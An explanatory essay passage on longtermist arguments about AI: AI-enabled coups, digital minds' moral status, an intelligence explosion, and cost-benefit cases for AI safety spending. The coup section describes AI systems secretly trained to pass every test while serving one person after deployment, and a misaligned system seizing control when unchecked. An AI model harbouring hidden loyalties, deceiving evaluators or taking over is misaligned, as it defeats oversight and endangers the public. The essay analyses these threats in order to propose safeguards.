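Rulers have always needed other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, by letting one person or a small group seize power without persuading soldiers and officials to join in. They describe three ways this could happen and propose safeguards.

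| Route to power | How it would work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state | Laws on government use of AI; systems that refuse to break the law or help with a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Someone at an AI company trains systems that pass every test but serve that person once an army has deployed them | Audits of how developers train models; strict security; buying military AI from several suppliers |
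| Exclusive access | A few people keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy | Sharing capabilities with several institutions; outside oversight of AI companies |

This threat grows as alignment improves, because a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy should therefore worry less about AI going rogue and more about who controls it. The two dangers can also occur together. A person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with weapons and can't easily ask other people to check it, which gives a misaligned system a good opportunity to take over.

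One proposed safeguard against coups is an AI army that refuses unlawful orders, but engineers would have to make it disobey its commanders in the right cases and no others. A ruler who can rewrite the law could also get around this safeguard. Two other proposals, buying AI systems from several suppliers and giving several institutions access to them, look more robust because they don't depend on one system judging correctly whether an order is lawful.

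A country or company could also come to dominate without a coup or a war. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so whoever first built large-scale industry in space could eventually have far more energy than everyone else combined. This is much more speculative than a military coup, since it depends on robots that can build factories with little human help.

No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for worrying about one depends on what future systems could do. But it relies on a familiar human motive, the desire for power, whereas the older argument about extinction requires a reason why a machine would seek power.

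### What would people owe to digital minds?

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's 2003 calculation belonged to minds run on computers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom asked how people should live alongside such minds. The paper's central idea is the "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more wellbeing than a person does from the same resources.

A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary in many ways. It might need no food, housing or medicine. Its designers could give it more intense pleasures than evolution gave us, without boredom, or they could give it desires that are very easy to satisfy. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds could outdo people on most of the popular theories of wellbeing, so no single theory has to be right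 for this to matter.

People could make two opposite mistakes about digital minds. The first is to neglect ones that matter morally. A company might run millions of them, delete each one when a better version comes out, and treat this as ordinary software maintenance. If these minds have experiences, this could resemble factory farming on a larger scale.

The other mistake is giving digital minds too much. Suppose a government shares $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million citizens, so each gets $10,000. If ten billion digital minds then qualify for the same payment, each share falls to about $99, which might be plenty for a computer program but would leave people to starve. Giving each mind a vote would let whoever could make the most copies decide elections. These sacrifices would benefit no one if the digital minds feel nothing.

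Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and people receive 0.01%. This would give someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing almost everything they want, and people would also do well if civilisation became rich enough. For example, 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Such a bargain would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing minds that willingly uphold it. They take seriously the objection that this sounds like breeding contented servants. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. That is a fair point, but a company could use the same argument to justify creating minds that enjoy being exploited.

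A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to ‘Sharing the World with Digital Minds’*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two reasons why digital interests might outweigh human ones. Each digital mind might benefit more than a person does, or there might be more digital minds than people. The distinction matters because many people deny that a large number of small benefits can justify ruining one life. They could reject the claims of a huge number of ordinary digital minds and still have to take seriously the claims of a single mind that benefits far more than a person does.

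Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and commercial pressures will make its behaviour a poor guide. Companies have a reason to make AI companions seem deeply emotional and to train AI workers to deny having feelings.

The field of digital minds is still small, and 80,000 Hours warns that it has few jobs available. The organisation, which published an article on the subject by Cody Fenwick, counts the moral status of digital minds among the top emerging challenges, meaning important problems that people don't yet understand well. Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it gave some of them the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. This avoids some harm if the models have feelings and has little downside otherwise.

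By 2026 Longview Philanthropy had a separate Digital Minds Fund. Macroscopic Ventures, which also supports work on AI welfare, planned to give away $100 million that year, but that sum also had to cover AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems, animal welfare and democracy. Digital minds therefore receive a small part of longtermist spending on AI.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse brought these concerns together in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect advanced AI to produce a series of "grand challenges", including coups, new weapons, digital minds and the ownership of space, each of which could change the course of history. They argue against the view that everything depends on alignment, in which people either fail and lose control for good, or succeed and let AI solve their remaining problems.

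The challenges are so hard because they would arrive so quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first bomb test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People still think at their normal speed, and parliaments still meet on their usual schedules.

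Their forecast of a century's progress in a decade starts when AI systems do as much research as all human scientists. They estimate that total research effort would then have to grow 1,000-fold over ten years, which they raise to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment is scarce. A 10,000-fold rise is about 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which they say the computing power for running AI is already growing. Better algorithms would make research effort grow even faster.

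The forecast requires AI to match human researchers across the board and then keep improving for years. It doesn't require intelligence to approach infinity, the part of Bostrom's picture that Thorstad attacked most effectively. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for Thorstad's bottlenecks with a single factor of ten. If mines, factories and clinical trials slow research by a factor of 1,000 instead, effort would have to grow a million-fold, or about fourfold a year. They project faster growth than that, so their conclusion holds up fairly well against this objection once AI has reached human level.

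Concentrating on alignment and then asking the aligned AI about everything else would work for only some problems. A coup could happen before superintelligence arrives, and rivals will more readily promise to share power while none of them knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start on power-sharing agreements early, and decision-makers to have good AI advisers before the rapid changes begin.

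### Surviving and flourishing

Five months later MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays in which he argues that avoiding catastrophe may be the smaller part of the problem. In the main calculation, from Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid one, on a scale where 100% is the best future we could feasibly reach.

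In MacAskill's example, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of what it could be. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival.

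The ratio is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing, here 4 × 9. The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last two use those of someone more optimistic about the future.

| Chance of surviving | Value of a surviving future | Loss from a poor future ÷ loss from not surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
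| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.2 |

The argument depends on whether a future in which humanity survives would achieve as little as 10% of its possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target. This could be because several things have to go right together, such as who holds power, which beings count morally and what people do with other stars. If the value of the future is the product of five such factors and humanity scores 63% on each, the result is only about 10%.

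This reasoning is much stronger on some moral views than on others. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, a pleasant society that stays on one planet achieves almost none of the possible value. But if value has a ceiling that such a society nearly reaches, *F* could be 95% and survival would be the bigger problem. The 36-fold ratio therefore depends partly on the same assumption that made Bostrom's stakes astronomical.

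MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell test the calculation further in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). If we compare raising *S* and *F* by one percentage point each, flourishing is 8 times as important rather than 36. They prefer 36 because it is based on removing the same fraction of each problem.

They also consider how the two problems might be connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and *F* at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and *F* at 1%. The averages are the same as before, but 95% of preventable catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so a future saved from catastrophe is worth only 1.9% on average. Making survival certain then gains about 0.4 points instead of 2, and the ratio rises to about 185.

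The model assumes that *F* is positive. If the typical surviving future contained more suffering than happiness, saving it would do harm. MacAskill doesn't dismiss that possibility, but he mostly leaves it aside in his essays.

A more surprising weakness is that the ratio depends heavily on what counts as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure of survival only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose nine in ten surviving futures are worth 1% and the tenth is worth 91%, which again averages 10%. By their definition, the ratio is still 36. But if a future worth 1% also counts as a catastrophe, as the ordinary definition of existential risk suggests, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 80% to 8%. Turning all the failures into good futures would then gain 83 points, while perfecting the good ones would gain less than 1. Changing the definition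 therefore makes avoiding catastrophe the larger problem, even though the possible futures and their probabilities stay the same.

So the disagreement is really about how value is distributed across possible futures. In January 2026 MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticised Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which says that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises their objection that the rule makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. If many futures fall in between, improving a middling one can matter as much as preventing a disaster. They may well be right, but the 36-fold figure isn't evidence for their view, because it would be the same whether or not many futures fall in between.

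MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his proposal is that work on flourishing may be hard to do well. A single foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but good rules for space or digital minds need laws and probably treaties, which some voters and companies will have reasons to oppose. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. If the problem is also 36 times larger in scale, it would have to be at least 360 times harder to solve for survival to be the higher priority. MacAskill evidently thinks that is possible, because he claims only that the two are of comparable priority.

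His practical aim is modest despite the size of the numbers. He wants to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make big decisions carefully and keep their options open. He doesn't want anyone to choose a perfect future now, because people in every century have been wrong about what matters.

### One scenario or one technology?

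Longtermists now have more than one reason to worry about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50% chance of being built and, if built, a 20% chance of escaping human control. If it stays under control, there is a 25% chance that a small group uses it to take power permanently. The total risk of either outcome is 50% × (20% + 80% × 25%), or 20%. If alignment proves easier and the chance of escape halves to 10%, the total falls only to about 16%, whereas halving the chance of AGI would cut it to 10%.

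Under the older concern, which was only about escape, either change would have halved the risk. The case for working on AI now depends much less on misalignment, but it depends as much as ever on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful, so someone who doubts that AI will become that powerful will doubt every part of the wider agenda.

The widening also changed how longtermists approach problems that are not inherently about AI. People worried about dictatorship, nuclear arsenals and moral progress long before language models existed, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents each as a problem that AI will make more urgent. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had come to take seriously the idea that human-level AI might arrive within three to five years, and that this made AI "the really big thing to focus on". A longtermist who works on space law or constitutional design can now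 most easily find a place in the field by explaining how that work relates to AGI.

In his October 2025 essay "Effective altruism in the age of AGI", MacAskill proposed that the whole movement take on the task of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well. He wanted it to keep working on global health and farm animals while adding neglected subjects such as the character of AI systems, digital minds, AI persuasion and the risk of coups. Some readers objected that he was giving too much weight to new ideas and too little to the people already achieving things, and pointed out that GiveWell had raised a record $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill's answer depended on his forecast for AI. He said the next two decades would probably bring more change than the past two centuries, so it would be surprising if the movement's old priorities were still the right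 ones.

Another critic supported the wider list of problems but feared that a movement devoted to solving them would become overconfident. Understanding consciousness or protecting people from AI persuasion might take decades of philosophy, and people who had built careers on quick solutions would be reluctant to admit that they needed so long. The critic therefore favored a long pause in AI development.

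MacAskill also favours slowing down, but thinks the first months matter most. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching the critical period from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. The critic replied that this changes when several problems all need solving. If each problem has a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and every decade of pause halves its chance of failure, then for one problem the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. If success requires solving four such problems, the first decade adds about 25 points and the second about 27. Adding to the list of problems that must be solved therefore strengthens the case for a long pause, which is awkward for anyone who has widened the list but thinks the first months matter most.

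## Does the case for working on AI still need longtermist premises?

MacAskill's wider agenda depends on caring how society turns out over centuries, but the older worry that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone may not. If that happens in the next few decades, most of the victims will be people alive now. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, suggested that even on a person-affecting view, fairly small reductions in existential risk could be highly cost-effective. Many people who work on AI safety agree.

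### The case from people alive today

Carl Shulman, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, quantified the idea in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. US government agencies would spend up to $4 million to save an American life, so the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is one in six, as Ord estimated, reducing that risk by a hundredth would be worth about $2.2 trillion ($1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100). Shulman thought the benefits would probably exceed the costs by more than a thousand to one.

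This calculation is generous, because it counts a death in ninety years as heavily as one tomorrow, and some of Ord's existential catastrophes would leave people alive. But Shulman's argument would still hold if the result were much too high. He attributed the lack of spending to politics, because governments pay for flood defences after a flood and lose interest as memories fade, and no voter remembers an AI catastrophe.

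Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 was an inefficient way to warn them about AI. Cotra had forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they knew.

Alexander also thought longtermism rarely changed what people should do. To find a case where it did, he had to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who ignores future generations would value each option at 100 million lives, whereas a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. He doubted that donors ever face such a choice.

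Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, went further in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He reduced the case to the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. With eight billion people alive, those chances amount to at least 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. He thought either claim was enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommended. Nanda is sceptical of the total view and cares much less about distant generations than about people alive today, but he wrote that this made basically no difference to what he did.

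He conceded that someone could accept his argument and still think that poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem. This concession is important because a 1% chance of extinction shows that a problem is large, but not how much another researcher or another million dollars would help.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from a similar threshold, at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years. Its author, a philosopher, complains that colleagues who dismiss AI risk seldom explain whether they think the risk is negligible or that we should ignore it even if it isn't. Neither position depends on what we owe to future generations.

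Yudkowsky relies least on probabilities. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes his article for *Time*, in which he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone who accepts their forecast has an overwhelming reason to stop AI development, even if they give no weight to future people. The dispute about the book is therefore mostly about whether the forecast is right, and a reader who puts the risk at 1% needs a different argument.

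In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for tools to pace automated AI development. Their request doesn't depend on concern for distant generations either. Someone who fears that AI systems will soon improve one another faster than people can check them has a reason to want such tools even if they care only about the next ten years.

### The American government's test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley replaced the rough 2021 calculation with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters.

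1. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade.
2. They assume that the package cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
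4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. The package costs less than $400 billion, so it passes.

About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if the government cares about neither foreigners nor people born later.

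The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is about a twentieth of the decade's total. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and with a higher value per life and a lower discount rate it gives benefits of more than 20 times the cost. But a 0.5-point reduction would remove over a quarter of the decade's risk, which seems optimistic for a package whose effects nobody has measured.

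AI is also a very small part of the package. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs, while about $300 billion goes to biological threats, including a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. The package could pass mainly because of its pandemic measures, so its overall result is only weak evidence about AI.

The AI work does much better when judged separately. At the same cautious values, spending $10 billion on it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century is about 1% per decade, so the work would need to remove only 1/700 of the decade's AI risk. This comparison is slightly too favorable to AI work, because Ord's 10% includes catastrophes in which machines take control and leave people alive. But even if half of his estimate involved no mass deaths,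 the work would only need to remove 1/350 of the remaining risk.

### Ord's reply

Ord welcomed the analysis in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* but doubted that it was enough to secure the money. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefits there would be 25 times smaller. On the cautious figures, Britain would be spending $400 billion to gain about $26 billion. Ord added that if the whole package barely passes a cost-benefit test, its least effective parts probably fail, and a careful government would fund only the rest.

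Ord mainly objected to leaving out humanity's future. He thought voters and politicians often find cost-benefit analysis dull or repellent, while concern for later generations can move them. He also thought governments may lead on moral questions, as they did in ending slavery. Caring about future people doesn't require unlimited sacrifice. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, wherever they live, and still think there are limits on what a government may take from its own citizens to help foreigners. The same limits could apply to helping people who live later.

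Shulman and Thornley worried about the argument from astronomical stakes because, taken alone, it would justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to buy minuscule reductions in risk. They were happy for longtermists to talk about the future to win support, but wanted them to promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens would willingly pay. That amount can include what citizens would pay out of moral concern. If Americans would each give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors, even though the refuges would save very few people alive today.

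The two sides ended up fairly close. Their remaining difference hardly matters for AI, because $10 billion over ten years is about $3 per American per year, far below the level at which a longtermist policy would become oppressive.

### What else could a donor buy?

A government's cost-benefit test is easy to pass, because the US government will spend about 1,500 times as much to save a life as a donor would need to spend on bednets. If Shulman and Thornley's package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. At that cost, it could be excellent public policy but a poor use of donations, since bednets save lives for far less.

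In 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland compared the options for donors, counting only the lives of people alive today. His figure for animals converts their suffering into human lives.

| Use of money | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Pandemic risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Bednets and similar health programmes | $4,500 |

AI ranks first, but the calculation behind that ranking is short. Lifland took a guess from 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk, and assumed the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. If the risk is 10% and eight billion people are alive, that saves eight million lives (8 billion × 10% × 1%), or one life per $375. The 1% guess helped put AI at the top of the 2017 career rankings, and nobody has tested it since. If the true figure is 0.1%, saving a life costs $3,750.

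The table's other estimates are no more certain. A published estimate for pandemics implied about $104,000 per life, which Lifland divided by roughly 100 because its authors had called it conservative and because the same work also prevents smaller outbreaks. The animal figure depends on how much weight a chicken's suffering gets relative to a person's. Lifland thought his estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, so the table can't show that work on AI is more cost-effective than work on animal welfare. He concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future generations.

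Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours raised the further problem of diminishing returns. The first billion dollars spent on existential risk might do a great deal of good, but donors and governments will probably spend tens or hundreds of billions over the coming decades. Todd guessed that a donation added to the end of that total does 10 to 100 times less good. Applying that discount to Lifland's figure gives $3,750 to $37,500 per life, so bednets are probably the better buy for someone who counts only people alive now.

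Funding has already grown enough to make this a practical concern. Suppose each doubling of annual spending removes another 1% of the risk. AI safety may receive $1.8 billion in 2026, 18 times the $100 million in Lifland's calculation, so the same reduction would cost 18 times as much, or $6,750 per life saved. If the danger is ten years away, donors would fund ten years of work instead of 30, and the cost would fall to $2,250 per life. These inputs are so uncertain that either AI safety or bednets could save lives more cheaply.

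A late catastrophe would also kill fewer of the people alive today, because most of them will have died of other causes by 2100. Lifland's method therefore overstates the benefit to them. This overstatement matters less if AGI arrives soon, and the median attendee at the February 2026 summit on existential risk gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033.

AI's hundredfold lead over nuclear war in Ord's estimates also shrinks. If a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening and would kill five billion people, the expected death toll is 250 million. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone gives 800 million, about three times as many. Most of the hundredfold gap depends on the belief that humanity would recover from a nuclear war and that its future after recovering would matter.

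### Does a longtermist have to put extinction first?

Someone who counts all future people equally can still challenge that belief about recovery. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the total view and an enormous expected future, and ask whether preventing extinction is still the best thing to fund.

They compare disasters using the ratio of the share of all present and future lives that a disaster destroys to the share of present lives it destroys. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills half the population and humanity soon recovers, the share of all lives lost is tiny and the ratio is close to 0. If the population instead stays forever at half of what it would otherwise have been, the ratio is again 1, and the disaster is as bad as extinction for each present life lost.

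The answer depends on what survivors decide about children.

| Model of fertility | What happens after a disaster kills many people but leaves property intact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms set family size | Survivors have families of the usual size, so the population never catches up | 1 |
| Malthusian | Each survivor has more land and resources and can afford more children, so the population recovers | Below 1 |
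| Barro–Becker, the standard economic model | Higher wages make time spent on children more costly, so after a large disaster people have fewer | Above 1 if more than about 13% die |

Only the Malthusian model supports the usual longtermist argument, but it fits modern societies badly because families have become smaller as people have become richer. AI could make it relevant again if machine workers multiply until shortages of energy or land limit the population. A society that lost half its members could then grow back.

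Alexandrie and Eden also consider saving lives today as a way to increase the future population, an alternative to preventing extinction. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and keeping wages and family sizes unchanged would require about $40,000 more to supply that person's share of the world's capital. In the Barro–Becker model, spending this $45,000 to add one person to a world of eight billion makes the population permanently larger by the same proportion. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 would add about 275 billion more, which is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic prevention but only about a quarter of what AI work would achieve if $1 billion bought a 1-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk.

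Alexandrie and Eden succeed in their narrow aim of showing that preventing extinction may not be the only way to affect the very long run. They don't recommend the scheme or trust the estimate, which assumes that people will make decisions about children in the same way for as long as humanity lasts.

Their ratio is less informative about AI in particular. They assume that governments divide their safety budgets so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. Under this assumption, governments can spend too little overall but can't neglect one risk more than the rest. Advocates of AI safety say that AI has been neglected in this way. If they are right, AI work could be a better use of money even where the ratio is the same.

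### Four different conclusions

People who argue about whether the case for AI safety depends on longtermism are often defending different conclusions. Each row in the table adds to the premises in the row above it.

| Conclusion | What has to be true about AI | How much future people have to count |
|---|---|---|
| AI deserves serious attention | It has perhaps a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe while people now alive are still living | Not at all |
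| Governments should spend more on it | About $10 billion would buy at least a small reduction in the risk | Not at all |
| It is the best use of the next donation | The next dollar does more good there than in global health or animal welfare | Not at all if a life costs $375; a fair amount if it costs $37,500 |
| It should take most of the available resources | It remains the best use after donors have spent billions more | Probably a great deal, unless catastrophe is close to certain |

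Alexander and Nanda make a good case for the first conclusion, and Shulman and Thornley for the second. Their arguments don't establish the third, because they don't show that AI work beats the best alternatives. Alexander later said that his concern rested on the idea that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. To believe this, he has to value something beyond the lives of people alive today, though he doesn't need a theory about the year 30,000.

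The case for working on AI requires less concern for future generations than longtermist arguments often suggest. At $37,500 per life, AI work is about an eighth as cost-effective as bednets at saving people alive now. To make up the difference, the future lives lost to extinction have to be worth about seven times the lives of everyone alive today, or nearly 60 billion lives. At ten billion lives a century, that is about six centuries. Matching Lifland's figure for animal welfare would take about 66 centuries. A donor has to believe it is good for those people to exist, but doesn't have to count a billion years of future people or accept strong longtermism. Todd similarly guessed that putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one.

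The fourth conclusion also depends on how a funder divides its money between moral outlooks. Under Karnofsky's worldview diversification, a funder could be convinced that AI is the best longtermist cause and still spend half its money on fighting malaria and helping farm animals.

### The concerns that depend most on the future

Lock-in loses most of its distinctive importance if only people alive today count. A dictatorship that lasts fifty years and one that lasts a million years are about equally bad for someone who will be dead within fifty years. That person still has good reason to fear an AI-enabled coup, but no extra reason to worry that the regime would be permanent.

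Caring about lock-in requires concern for later generations, but not the total view's more disputed claim that it is good to create happy people. The future loss from extinction consists entirely of people who never exist, whereas under a permanent dictatorship future people exist and live badly. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still want whoever is born in 2500 to be free.

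Concern for digital minds depends on the future in another way. If some AI systems already have experiences, their treatment matters now to anyone who cares about minds unlike our own. But most of the concern is for vast numbers of minds that companies may create later. Someone who counts only existing beings can ignore those minds, but someone who thinks it is wrong to create miserable beings can't, even if they see no value in creating happy ones. Spreading happy digital minds through space has hardly any appeal without something like the total view.

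MacAskill made a related objection in his reply to Alexander. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years, but he thought the agreement between longtermists and others was fragile. He wanted advocates to promote their goals, because people who adopt only the means may do something unhelpful when circumstances change. For example, people who cut back on meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which causes more animal suffering because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow.

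If AI progress slowed for ten years, people who had joined the field out of fear for their own lives might leave, while longtermists would still have reason to prepare. People focused on extinction could also overlook the possibility that engineers solve alignment but someone uses AI to lock in bad values, which MacAskill thought could eliminate a large part of the future's value. People who care mainly about themselves and their contemporaries might decide that aligned AI could benefit them enough to justify the danger, a possibility Bostrom examined in a 2026 paper.

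## Would people who care only about those now alive want the same from AI?

Bostrom raised this problem in 2003, in the less well-known second half of his paper on astronomical waste, where he asked what follows on a person-affecting view. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive at the time, a loss he thought was on a similar scale to those from world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important but would not dominate everything else.

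But Bostrom added that technology might advance so fast that some people already alive would live to enjoy a settled universe, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, so avoiding extinction becomes enormously important again, at least if the later years are as good as the earlier ones. However, people now alive would also need the technology to arrive before they die of old age, so anyone who cares only about them has to balance safety against speed.

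### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will certainly die without it. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

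He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose an aligned superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

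The table shows how this limit changes with the length and quality of life after a successful launch.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

AI is still the most important issue for someone who accepts these figures. At a 20% risk, launching adds 1,080 years to average life expectancy, far more than any other policy would. But that person would want to launch, while a longtermist facing the same risk would want to wait.

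Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable, and he told a reader who thought he did that saying so would be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that expected years of life go up. It treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40, although few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years. It also leaves out future generations and the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

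### How long should the patient wait?

In Bostrom's next model, safety research steadily reduces the risk, but people keep dying while they wait. He assumes a death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after it. If the risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, his equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of about 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by nearly two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, and this loss would roughly cancel the gain from lower risk. The launch point is the same whether the risk starts at 20% or 80%, though a higher starting risk takes longer to bring down to that point.

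The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, someone who faces a 50% risk at the start should wait only 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table gives the best delay when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

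| What the model includes | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A 3% annual discount on later years | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The discount, and life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Both of these, and diminishing returns to extra life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

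Discounting future years favours delay because it reduces the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. If life would also be better after the launch, that favours speed, because waiting means more years without the improvement. Diminishing returns favour caution, since the thousandth extra year is worth less than the tenth.

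These delays are very short by longtermist standards. In the simplest version of the 2026 model, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months when the risk is low. In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, it is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

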